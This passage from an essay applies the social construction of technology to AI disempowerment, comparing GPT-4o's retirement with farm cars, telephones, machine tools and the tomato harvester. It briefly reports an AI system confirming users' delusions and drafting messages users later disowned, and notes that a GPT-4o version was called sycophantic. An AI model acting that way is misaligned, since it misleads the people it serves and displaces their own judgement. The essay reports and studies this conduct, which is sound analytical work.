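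About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13% described it as a tool that the writer depended on, often after months spent learning how it behaved and building work around it. About 6% did both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice a huge blow. Others said little about its qualities and objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, but the statistics show only a correlation between language about lost choice and language about rights.

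*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) compares comments by Japanese and English speakers, and here too some users treated GPT-4o as a companion and others as a tool. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost bond. An English speaker found that the new model contradicted itself and wanted the old one as an alternative. The comments were hand-picked for clarity, so they show the range of views but not how common each was.

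Other people regarded the model as a hazard. Critics had called one version almost sycophantic, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an article that links GPT-4o's fate to lawsuits over suicides. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Anyone who shares that worry would see the protest as evidence that the model was flawed.

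That study treats the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement that something useful had gone. It found that the models differed, but not in empathy. This counts against users who called the newer models cold, if the study's clinical measure captures what they meant by warmth. It doesn't address the complaint of people who had built their work around GPT-4o and found that its replacement did the work worse.

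For OpenAI, GPT-4o was a product with a cost. Its launch had brought the biggest jump in revenue that the ChatGPT app had seen, according to the app-tracking firm Appfigures. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was retiring the model so that it could concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI gave no safety reason in the announcement, so the view that safety or the lawsuits drove the decision is an inference.

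These disagreements pass Pinch and Bijker's stricter test, because they affected what OpenAI built. OpenAI says that complaints from people who wanted a companion directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A chatbot's purpose is about as open as the bicycle's was in 1880, and for the same reason. Different groups want different things from it, and a designer can build for any of them.

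### Who ended the dispute

OpenAI's announcement reads like an attempt at closure by redefinition. Many protesters had asked for a particular model, but OpenAI described what they wanted as conversational warmth, help with creative ideas and more time to adjust, and said that its newer models now provided the first two. That might well satisfy someone who used GPT-4o as a tool, but not someone who thought of it as a friend, because a stranger with the same manners can't replace a friend. The second revolt suggests that many users did not accept the newer models as a substitute.

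The dispute therefore ended without closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense. One group still saw the problem as unsolved, and it lost because OpenAI owned the machine. Cyclists who disliked the safety bicycle could keep riding the high-wheelers they owned, but ChatGPT subscribers had no copy of GPT-4o, which ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. SCOT explains closure by what groups come to believe, which may matter less for software that a company can switch off remotely than it did for bicycles.

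Chatbots also change too quickly for their meanings to settle as the safety bicycle's did over nineteen years. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had improved in response to the complaints, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

### What carries over to disempowerment

The campaign gives the disempowerment argument some support. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take a growing part in culture and human relationships, and people attached to an AI system have a reason to resist anyone who wants to limit it. Users of companion apps had already shown similar attachment on a smaller scale. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described the change as a death. After another app, Soulmate, closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service.

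But the movement was small, at 381 accounts, and it failed. People at OpenAI switched off a system that some customers loved. This is some evidence against the idea that attachment alone will make AI impossible to withdraw, but it is weak because OpenAI replaced one AI system with another and gave up nothing by doing so. A government that tried to remove companion chatbots altogether would face opposition from many more people, who would have much more to lose.

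The dispute offers almost no evidence about the competition premise, because nobody proposed to manage without AI. Protesters wanted GPT-4o, OpenAI wanted them on GPT-5.2, and one user who was ready to give up on ChatGPT talked about getting used to Gemini, Google's rival chatbot. Even if people agreed completely on what a chatbot is for, they might still not know whether a law firm or a newspaper can survive without one.

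OpenAI's two decisions bear more closely on the reliance premise. In August 2025, the company faced a loud protest from paying customers who could leave for a competitor, and it gave way almost immediately. By February 2026, very few people still used the model, on OpenAI's own figures, and the company held firm. Both decisions fit the premise that institutions listen to people in proportion to how much they need them. They fit OpenAI's explanation, that its newer models had improved in the meantime, equally well. The two explanations would predict different decisions if many paying customers rejected a replacement that OpenAI considered better.

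## Farmers, cars and telephones: what users can refuse

ChatGPT subscribers who wanted to keep GPT-4o couldn't, because they had no copy of it. American farmers of the early twentieth century had more control over the car. They could refuse to buy one, or buy one and jack it up to use it for another job. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, describe both responses. Earlier SCOT research had mostly studied how people design new machines. Kline and Pinch asked whether users could reopen the question of what a machine is for after its design had settled.

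### The devil wagon

The first cars in the American countryside mostly carried rich city people out for a drive. Horses bolted and overturned buggies, chickens died on the road, and farm women complained that they no longer dared to drive a buggy. Farmers called the car the "devil wagon". Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned it, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of each car with a red flag. Some farmers ploughed up roads in Minnesota, and in 1909 a group near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars.

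If this campaign had succeeded, Kline and Pinch suggest, the car might have remained a short-distance city vehicle. But manufacturers, who had nearly run out of wealthy city customers, began building cheaper cars for rutted country roads, above all Ford's Model T, released in late 1908. That summer the National Grange, a farmers' organisation, had already resolved that the car was "a permanent feature of modern life". By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households.

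The new cars addressed the complaint that motoring was only for the rich. Critics had also warned that the car would ruin local schools, churches and shops, which depended on people travelling by horse. Nobody addressed that complaint, and according to Kline and Pinch, it faded because the countryside changed just as the critics had feared, as families began driving to larger towns.

This part of the story most resembles gradual disempowerment. Each family that bought a car could travel further, and its purchase could help close the village school even if no family wanted that. A family could refuse the car and keep its horse, but it would still lose the school if enough of its neighbours drove elsewhere.

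### An engine for the washing

Farmers who bought cars soon found uses for them that most manufacturers hadn't planned. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to raise the rear axle on blocks and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others ran washing machines, hay balers and cider presses in the same way, and a rancher used a Cadillac to shear his sheep. By 1915 a farmer in Maine was using his car for so many jobs that tax assessors couldn't decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

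Not everyone on the farm had this freedom. Operating and repairing machinery was part of a farm man's identity, and Kline and Pinch found only one woman who used a car this way herself, an independent farmer who pulled a hay rake with hers in 1918. In a photograph from about 1930, a Kansas farmer has jacked up a Model T to power a washing machine, but his daughter is doing the washing. Some women travelled and traded more widely once they had a car. Others, who had been good with a horse and buggy, never learned to drive and came to depend more on men. The users who reshaped the car were mostly those who already had mechanical skill and authority over it.

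Most manufacturers disliked the practice. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about it in 1906, six were firmly opposed, mainly because it could damage the engine or the gears. Ford took a friendlier view and for years advertised the Model T as the "universal car". In 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce, other companies brought out many kits that turned a car into a tractor. Kline and Pinch counted 22 manufacturers of these kits, which cost between $97.50 and $350.

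By then Ford was turning against conversions, because it wanted to sell farmers a car, a truck and a tractor separately. In 1916 it threatened to drop dealers who converted its cars, and in 1918 it warned that altered cars would lose their warranty. The tractor manufacturers' association asked the War Industries Board, which controlled steel supplies, to prohibit tractor kits. It isn't clear whether the board agreed.

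Better products probably did more than these threats to stop farmers using their cars for farm work. Manufacturers brought out smaller and cheaper tractors, and government loans in the 1930s helped farmers buy them. Families who were short of money kept using the car for everything, and one company was still advertising its tractor kit in 1940. By the early 1950s farm families had stopped ploughing and grinding grain with their cars.

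Kline and Pinch conclude that users influenced the technology, since manufacturers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what farmers had done. But farmers were not the only cause. Ford's secretary told a correspondent in 1908 that Ford was already designing a tractor, nine years before the rush of kits. Even on the reading most generous to users, farmers rejected the manufacturers' idea of what a car was for and ended up with more machinery than the manufacturers had first tried to sell them.

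Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, found something similar in the electrification of the countryside before the Second World War. Many farm people opposed it, bought fewer appliances than its promoters wanted and used them in their own way. He calls this "transformative resistance" because it helped shape the technology, though it didn't keep electricity off the farms.

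### Giving up the telephone

The telephone is a more unusual case, because farm families gave it up after adopting it. Claude Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone lost it between 1920 and 1940. The figures below come from *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*, a US Department of Agriculture census table.

| Year | Farms with a telephone | Share of all farms |
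|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,498,493 | 38.7% |
| 1930 | 2,139,194 | 34.0% |
| 1940 | 1,526,954 | 25.0% |
| 1945 | 1,866,109 | 31.8% |
| 1950 | 2,057,556 | 38.2% |
| 1959 | 2,406,405 | 65.0% |

The number of farms with a telephone fell by 39% in twenty years, while the total number of farms fell by about 5%, so farm closures explain little of the drop. The Great Depression doesn't explain all of it either, because more than a third of the loss came before the 1930 census. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 86% to 67% in Iowa, where most farms had had one, and from 23% to 5% in Arkansas.

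Many of these telephones ran on homemade systems. *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (Indiana Magazine of History, 2013) describes small systems that farmers set up themselves, some of which connected only two households. *Early Last-Mile Telephones* (Lewis, 2026) reports that much of the rural equipment was deteriorating by the 1930s, and that some writers also blame the cost of service. A family might therefore have given up its telephone because it no longer thought the service worth the money, couldn't pay, or had a line that no longer worked.

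Sally Wyatt, an STS scholar, devised terms for these differences when she studied people who didn't use the internet. Resisters have never used a technology because they don't want to. Rejecters have tried it and chosen to stop. The excluded have never had access, and the expelled have lost access against their will. Her chapter appeared in a collection on how users shape technologies, which Oudshoorn and Pinch introduce in *How Users and Non-Users Matter* (2003).

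The census figures combine rejecters, who chose to give up the telephone, with the expelled, who could no longer afford it. Farm people kept using their cars for many purposes through the same hard years, which hints that some families may have decided the car was worth its cost and the telephone wasn't. But families who cancelled because they couldn't afford the service aren't evidence that people control technology.

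Lewis credits the growth in farm telephones in the 1950s to federal loans under the Rural Telephone Act of 1949. But the share of farms with a telephone had been rising since 1940, so the loans can't have started the recovery. Fewer farms had a telephone in 1959 than in 1920, but the share was much higher because the total number of farms had fallen from about 6.5 million to about 3.7 million.

That fall in the number of farms is a reason not to draw too much comfort from the telephone. A farm is both a household and a business. A family without a telephone could still grow and sell its corn, so it could manage without one for twenty years. A tractor affected how much land a family could work and at what cost, and farmers without one had to sell in the same markets as farmers with one. Between 1940 and 1959, as tractors spread, more than a third of American farms disappeared. The USDA figures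 don't show why, and farmers left the land for many reasons. But the competition premise is about machines like the tractor, and we can learn little about those from the telephone.

### Bringing AI home

What happens after a household accepts a new machine is the subject of domestication theory, which the media scholar Roger Silverstone developed with Eric Hirsch and David Morley in the early 1990s. The name compares a new device to a wild animal that a family has to tame. They distinguished four stages:

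- Appropriation: the household acquires the device and makes it its own.
- Objectification: it finds the device a place in the home, which also expresses the family's tastes and ranks.
- Incorporation: the device becomes part of daily routines.
- Conversion: the household uses the device, or talk about it, to show the outside world what kind of people they are.

The farm car fits this scheme well. A family bought it, treated it as the men's machine, and worked it into the week's washing and egg deliveries. When Schmidt explained his belt drive, he added that it would let a farmer "be in style with any city man". His remark is an example of conversion. The theory is useful because it covers what people do with a machine after they buy it. It also assumes that the household does most of the taming.

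Some conversations with AI systems look like the reverse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the disempowerment paper.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered by this definition.

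The team could rarely tell a user's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or value-laden decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote out complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users came back for the next one.

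Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential for reality distortion, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. When moderate cases are included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

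They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and most of them expressed no regret. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then disowned it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many people who regret an action never go back to tell the chatbot, so these rates are probably too low.

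The precise figures deserve some caution. The classifier came within one step of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, so rating a moderate case as severe would count as a near match. The sample also covers only one company's users for one week.

The trend is harder to interpret, and the team doesn't settle on a cause. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about personal matters, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Two new Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was gradual, and the people who chose to leave ratings may also have changed.

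Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. Users can object to harms they notice, but they have no reason to object to a flattering falsehood they believe.

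This complicates the hopeful lesson of the farm car, that manufacturers respond to what users do. AI companies also respond to users, and they use ratings like these to train models. If users give high ratings to a chatbot that takes over their judgement, their influence could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training on preferences could plausibly make chatbots more disempowering, but this test doesn't show that it does.

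These conversations are also far from gradual disempowerment. The paper connects the two by suggesting that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work no longer reflects what the human members value, important work could drift away from human values. The data offer little support for this so far, since the problem was concentrated in private life, where nobody is competing to hand over decisions fastest, and was rarest in software work, where commercial pressure is strong. Even so, someone who relies on a chatbot to decide whether to shower or eat first, as one group of users did, would find it hard to become a rejecter.

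### What people say about AI

It is much easier to find out what people think of AI than whether they have stopped using it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. It found that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. This distinction is sensible and close to the one that matters for disempowerment.

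But nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, and opinions are a poor guide to what people will do later. A farmer who cursed cars in 1905 could easily have owned a Model T by 1915. The telephone figures are better evidence of abandonment because census takers counted households that no longer had a telephone. A similar count for AI would have to separate people who stopped by choice from those who lost access, like the GPT-4o users, and private use from use at work, where an employee may not have a choice.

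### The writers' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters won the right to refuse AI by acting collectively. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike in May 2023 for 148 days. Under the contract that followed, AI can't count as a writer, and text it produces can't count as source material. Without the second rule, a studio could generate a rough story, hire a writer to adapt it, and pay and credit the writer for less than a full script. Studios can't require writers to use AI and must disclose whether any material they give writers came from it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

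This refusal was limited, since the writers didn't win a ban on AI in studios or settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that studios may not. Like the farmers with their belts and pulleys, the writers mainly secured a say in how a new technology would be used in their work.

The writers had this power because studios couldn't make new scripted programmes for long without them. The reliance premise implies that they would lose it if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, and a union has to win such terms again each time they expire. The writers' success in 2023 is good evidence that refusal works while employers need the people who refuse, but it doesn't show what happens once employers stop needing them.

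Customers may keep their leverage longer than workers do. Car manufacturers improved their cars for country roads because they needed rural buyers, and a company whose workers are all AI systems would still need someone to buy its products. But customers need money, and most people earn theirs by working. A boycott would put little pressure on a company if the boycotters had lost their incomes, or if the company sold mainly to other companies.

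### When collective refusal lasts

Evidence that individuals can refuse a technology doesn't show that firms can. Someone who avoids chatbots at home gives up some convenience and can change their mind later, but a firm that avoids AI while its rivals use it to cut costs may go out of business before it can reconsider, although firms also adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with costs.

The writers' contract dealt with this difficulty better than any single studio could have. The Guild negotiated with an alliance representing all the major studios, so the limits put none of them at a disadvantage against the others. Britain's factory laws did the same for mill owners within the country, as did the cycling federation's ban on recumbents for racers. In each case one body could bind the main competitors, and breaking the rule carried a penalty.

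The campaign against the car had neither advantage. A county could close its roads, but manufacturers kept selling cars elsewhere, and no organisation kept the farmers united once cars met their needs. By then, the leaders who might have organised a wider refusal were recommending the car to their members. Collective refusal has lasted where it included the rivals who would have gained from breaking it, and where its members still wanted it after the technology improved.

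On the first count, the writers are more exposed than the cycling federation was, because film-makers can reach an audience without signing a contract with the Guild. If people outside the contract can use AI to make programmes that draw viewers away, the studios will have a reason to demand weaker terms, even if every writer still opposes them.

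## Machine tools and AI companies: who gets to shape a technology

The screenwriters of 2023 won a say in how studios used AI, but they had no part in designing it. American machinists were in a similar position after the Second World War. They had strong unions and their employers depended on them, yet they had almost no part in decisions about the machines that managers hoped would replace them. In an essay about the machinists, *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the historian David Noble argued that the people with the power to choose a design build their own interests into it. He told the story at greater length in his book *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011).

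### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal from a piece until it has the right shape. Machinists guided it with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by hand, eye and ear. Factories mostly used machine tools for small batches of different parts, so an automatic version had to be easy to set up for a new job. By the end of the war, engineers knew how to make a machine follow electrical signals, but getting the instructions onto a tape was harder.

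In 1946 and 1947, General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms found one solution, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back produced identical parts automatically. GE's version was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. In principle, a small workshop could have used it without programmers or a computer.

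The rival system, numerical control, took the machinist out of this step. In 1949 John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, persuaded the US Air Force to pay for its development. He brought in engineers from MIT, who had a milling machine working three years later. A programmer in an office turned the drawing of a part into a mathematical description, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. In theory, the operator only had to load the metal and press the buttons.

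Numerical control won, partly for technical reasons. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts so complicated that the tool had to move along four or five axes at once, which a machinist couldn't do by hand and so couldn't record. GE's record-playback system used about 200 electronic tubes, copied any error in the pattern it followed, and couldn't yet play a tape back faster than the machinist had cut the part. Its engineers thought they could fix such faults, but they ran out of money. GE also dealt only with the companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never saw it.

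But most metalworking jobs were well within a machinist's ability, so these limits don't explain why nobody developed record-playback for ordinary work. Noble argues it was because managers wanted control of the shop floor. GE had just lost a national strike led by machinists, and with record-playback a machinist would still have set the pace of the work. One visitor to a demonstration asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management—and why shouldn't we have it?"

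Interviews like this are Noble's best evidence about motives, but he conducted many of them decades after the events, and important Air Force records no longer existed. He also intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement. According to the Society for the History of Technology, its reception was sharply polarised. His account of who paid for numerical control depends less on people's memories of their motives.

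### The Air Force as customer

The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, only one machine-tool builder was willing to put its own money into the system. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in a laboratory at MIT, the system's promoters persuaded the Air Force to buy more than 100 for its contractors' factories and to pay the contractors to learn to use them.

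The Air Force also promoted a single programming language, APT, which could describe very complex parts but required a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Some aircraft companies resisted because they already had simpler languages that worked. They gave in because their military contracts covered their costs. Smaller firms had no such help, and those that couldn't afford APT lost the chance to do military work. Noble judged that the standard delayed simpler languages for a decade.

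Some people in the Air Force disagreed with this course. Thomas Edwards, assigned to monitor the MIT project in 1951, argued that recording movements would be much cheaper for most machine tools. But MIT's engineers insisted on numerical instructions, and the Air Force had already invested heavily in their work. Edwards eventually left in frustration. Joseph Columbro, a colleague who had agreed with him, remembered him as "just a voice in the wilderness". Thirty years later, Columbro was managing a machine shop and complaining that its numerical control machines were unreliable.

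Other designs were workable too. Albert Thomas, an inventor from Virginia, developed a simpler numerical system that needed no feedback from the machine, but he never managed to sell it in the United States. By 1972, according to Noble, 90% of Japanese machines used this simpler and cheaper kind of control.

This history weakens the competition premise. The Air Force paid many American firms to adopt numerical control, and firms didn't adopt it mainly to keep up with more efficient rivals. But the history suggests that people could lose influence even without competitive pressure. Managers wanted to depend less on machinists, and Noble found that firms rarely checked afterwards whether the new equipment had paid for itself. If managers today value independence from their workers for its own sake, they may hand work to AI even if no rival forces them to, and an agreement that removed the rivalry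 wouldn't stop them.

### Skill on the shop floor

The new machines still needed operators toSpot and correct problems before they ruined the part, because cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes. Many manufacturers put unskilled workers on the machines at first, then quickly raised the grade of the job. Operators also recovered some control over their pace. In some workshops, Noble found the speed dials all set to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate. Managers sometimes locked the dials, but then the operators couldn't make the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

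Later machines had small computers that let operators change a program on the spot. GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, didn't allow its operators to do this. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators with the same kind of machines routinely edited programs. Their union had hired a government computing centre to study the technology, appointed its own "data shop steward" to examine new systems, and won a right to take part in decisions about them. Noble calls this unusual even for Norway. The union was exceptionally powerful, and the law supported it.

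Evidence from beyond Kongsberg points the same way. Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), which used a 1986–87 survey of American production managers in 21 industries, found that technology and the market alone didn't determine whether blue-collar workers programmed the machines. Workers had the most opportunity to do so in small plants belonging to small firms. Today, *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators*, an entry in the US government's O*NET database of occupations, lists modifying programs and writing simple ones among the job's core tasks.

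So firms could divide the work around the same machine in very different ways. But operators kept or regained skilled work largely because the machines couldn't produce good parts without them. This is the reliance premise applied to a workshop. An AI system that could notice a worn tool and correct its own program would remove the operators' main source of leverage, and even a union as strong as Kongsberg's would then have to rely on the law.

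Record-playback has an uncomfortable parallel in AI, because language models also learn from records of human work. Record-playback inspired *Player Piano*, a novel about automation by Kurt Vonnegut, who was a publicist at GE. Noble objects that Vonnegut missed the technology's advantage for workers, since every new part would require a new recording and therefore a machinist. But language models can apply what they learn to tasks that nobody has recorded, and AI companies are trying hard to overcome the limitation behind the advantage Noble saw.

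Firms that did without the new machines often survived for a long time. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times, in *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*, reported on a Harvard survey, co-authored by Kelley, of more than 1,300 American metalworking plants. More than half of the plants had no computer-controlled machinery, 36 years after MIT's demonstration. This suggests that firms could refuse the machines without quickly failing, though the survey left out plants that had already closed. The researchers also warned that American manufacturers would lose jobs and sales to foreign competitors if they didn't automate.

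### The tomato harvester

California's tomato growers had much less time. The University of California developed a mechanical harvester and a tomato firm enough to withstand it. In 1963, according to de la Peña (2013), about 60 machines picked roughly 1% of the state's industrial crop. Five years later, more than 1,450 machines picked 95% of it.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner made the tomato harvester a famous example of a machine with political effects. He put the saving at about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

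Other accounts give different numbers for the growers. Carlisle-Cummins reports that 4,428 of 5,000 went out of business within five years and calls this an 82% consolidation, although her figures work out to 89%. The Henry Ford museum's account of the harvester, *Contradictory Impacts*, gives a fall of 82% by 1971. Whichever count is right, most growers were gone within about a decade.

The harvester supports the competition premise much better than the machine tools do. A small grower who disliked the harvester still had to compete with tomato growers whose costs had fallen. People dispute what would have happened without it. By one account, the harvester saved an industry that would have moved to Mexico when Mexican guest workers went home. If so, many of the jobs, and perhaps many of the farms, would have disappeared anyway. The harvester would then be less to blame for those losses,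 but the competition would still have been as severe.

But the pace of the change was not inevitable. Science for the People compares tomatoes with cotton, which took 30 years to make the same shift in California. It partly credits the United Farm Workers for the faster change in tomatoes, because the better pay they won gave growers a stronger reason to mechanise. But it attributes more of the difference to how research was organised, since cotton scientists had mostly worked independently of one another. Public institutions therefore had some control over when the harvester arrived and what kind of farm it suited, while small growers had very little control over what happened next.

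### Groups without a voice

The machinists and the small growers expose a weakness in SCOT. In a 1986 reply to Pinch and Bijker, Stewart Russell objected that a historian who follows the groups arguing over a design can leave out those that have no voice in it. GE's engineers didn't tell the machinists' union about record-playback. A historian who followed only the arguments over the tape would find engineers, Air Force officers and machine builders, and could easily conclude that the design mattered to no one else.

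Winner took the criticism further in 1993, in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Constructivists had promised to open the "black box" of technology and show the social choices inside. He complained that they paid too little attention to how a technology affected people once the choices were made, or to who had been excluded from making them. He called their view of society pluralist, meaning that they saw many groups competing for influence, none with a lasting advantage.

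Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman developed this point in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), arguing that SCOT implicitly assumes that the groups are equal and that every relevant group is present when people design a technology. In the machine-tool case, the groups were far from equal. Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor, built a recording system much like GE's at about the same time, but couldn't afford the patents to protect it because his company had started with only $10,000. The Air Force could spend thousands of times that amount on the alternative.

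Klein and Kleinman also want historians to ask how social structures shape the groups themselves. Machinists often worked more slowly than they could, partly because management might cut the rate for a job if they finished it too quickly. This gave managers a reason to distrust them and to want machines that set the pace. The payment system had helped create the conflict before anyone proposed controlling machines by tape, so a history of the technology should also explain how the two groups came to have opposing preferences.

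The founders of SCOT accepted much of this. Klein and Kleinman report that Pinch and others joined in the criticism. The method allows a historian to include people who had no part in the design, as Pinch and Bijker did with the people who threw stones at cyclists. But adding machinists to the list of groups doesn't explain why they lost.

Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, tries to supply the explanation. He accepts SCOT's main finding, that designs could have been different, and adds that capitalism gives some people much more power to choose among them. He argues that Soviet factories were run much like Western ones because the Soviets had imported Western machines and methods, which already incorporated control from above. He therefore doesn't take the similarity as evidence that the technology required such control.

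His reply is plausible, but an appeal to structure can become a new kind of determinism if it explains every outcome equally well. Kongsberg and the small plants Kelley studied also operated in market economies, yet their workers had more control. Structure therefore made the machinists' defeat likely but not certain.

### Who designs AI

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, partly because the computers cost so much. Their staff decide what a model learns from, what it refuses to do and when to withdraw it. Feenberg uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make technical decisions without consulting the people who have to live with them. Customers have some influence, as OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o protests showed. But someone can lose a job to a model, or have a benefits claim decided with its help, without ever having been a customer.

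Open-weight models change this to some extent. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. GPT-4o's users couldn't keep it when its maker lost interest, but they could have kept an open-weight model. How much power this spreads depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. A hospital may be happy with a model that is a year behind, but a company competing to write software or discover drugs may not be. Open weights give more people a say in AI, but they also make it harder to limit AI or agree to stop it, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

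Companies influence the rules as well as the models. In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) discusses the slogan "permissionless innovation", which supporters use to argue that technology companies should be free of needless regulation. He traces such ideas to a long campaign by large corporations and conservative donors. He argues that movements opposing a powerful industry usually lack the resources to win alone and need allies such as unions, small businesses or companies from another industry.

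An AI company that supports regulation could be an ally of this sort. It could also be supporting a rule that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't, as the large aircraft companies could afford APT. It would help to know whether the company supported the rule before or after negotiating its contents, and whether the rule would prevent anything the company wanted to do.

### What a few decision-makers could change

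Concentration makes it harder to describe AI as an impersonal force. If a few boards of directors decide what the most advanced systems are like, a government can identify the people responsible, inspect their work and bind them by law, which would be far harder to do with every firm that uses AI. A single large customer can also shape a technology. The Air Force changed what the machine tool industry built by paying for one kind of machine, and a government could use its spending to favour AI that keeps people in charge of decisions.

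But a small number of decision-makers can still be trapped by competition. Feenberg recalls that Marx blamed capitalism's harms on the market instead of on greedy individuals. A factory owner who ignored the market's pressures would go out of business, and somebody else would take his place. The head of an AI company might make the same argument against slowing down. The argument is reasonable for one company acting alone, but much weaker when all the leading companies use it to oppose a rule that would bind them equally.

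Concentration also makes SCOT less reassuring. Society can shape AI even if most people in it have no influence over the technology. A few thousand engineers, executives, investors and officials are part of society, and their disagreements could determine what AI becomes. A historian could later write an excellent constructivist account of those disagreements, but it would not be evidence that anyone else had kept their influence.

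### Losing power to people or to AI

Disempowerment could mean that most people lose influence to a small group, or that everybody loses it, including the people who run the companies and the state. The philosopher Philip Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, distinguishes the power to bring about an outcome from power over another person. If a small group used AI to rule, its members would have power over everyone else. If everyone lost influence, a chief executive might still give orders, but only those an AI system recommended, because overruling it would ruin the company. She would have power over her staff but hardly any power to change the company's direction.

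Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with humanity as a whole losing influence, but the reliance premise applies equally to rule by a few. A government or company that doesn't need people's work can ignore those people, whether a person or an AI system runs it. The history of technology is much better evidence about people losing influence to other people than about humanity losing it to machines. Managers gained from numerical control, or expected to, and large growers gained from the harvester, but people as a whole didn't lose influence to the machine in either case.

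The remedies for the two dangers can also conflict. Spreading control of AI among more people, through unions, public ownership or open models, would make rule by a few less likely. But preventing a competition that nobody can leave may require an authority strong enough to bind every competitor, and that authority could become the small group that rules. The Kongsberg case suggests one way to reduce the conflict, which is to give the people affected a legal right to examine the systems and take part in decisions about them, without giving each person a separate system to control.

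Rule by a few could also turn into a loss of influence for everyone. Once workers and voters had lost their leverage, only the rulers' own caution would stop them from handing more decisions to AI, and they might still be competing with one another. But people who have worked hard to gain control have a strong reason to keep it. GE's managers, who wanted to take control from the machinists, would probably have objected strongly to a machine that took it from them.

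## Electricity networks and AI data centres: when a system becomes hard to change

Thomas Edwards argued for record-playback in 1951, while numerical control was still a laboratory project. Ten years later, switching to record-playback would have meant replacing machines, retraining programmers and rewriting contracts. Large technical systems become harder to change as investment, skills and institutions build up around them, an effect the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum. Momentum matters to the disempowerment argument because it could make a loss of human influence hard to reverse even without competitive pressure.

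### Three cities

Hughes's *Networks of power* (1983) compares how Berlin, Chicago and London acquired electricity between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same equipment but built very different systems.

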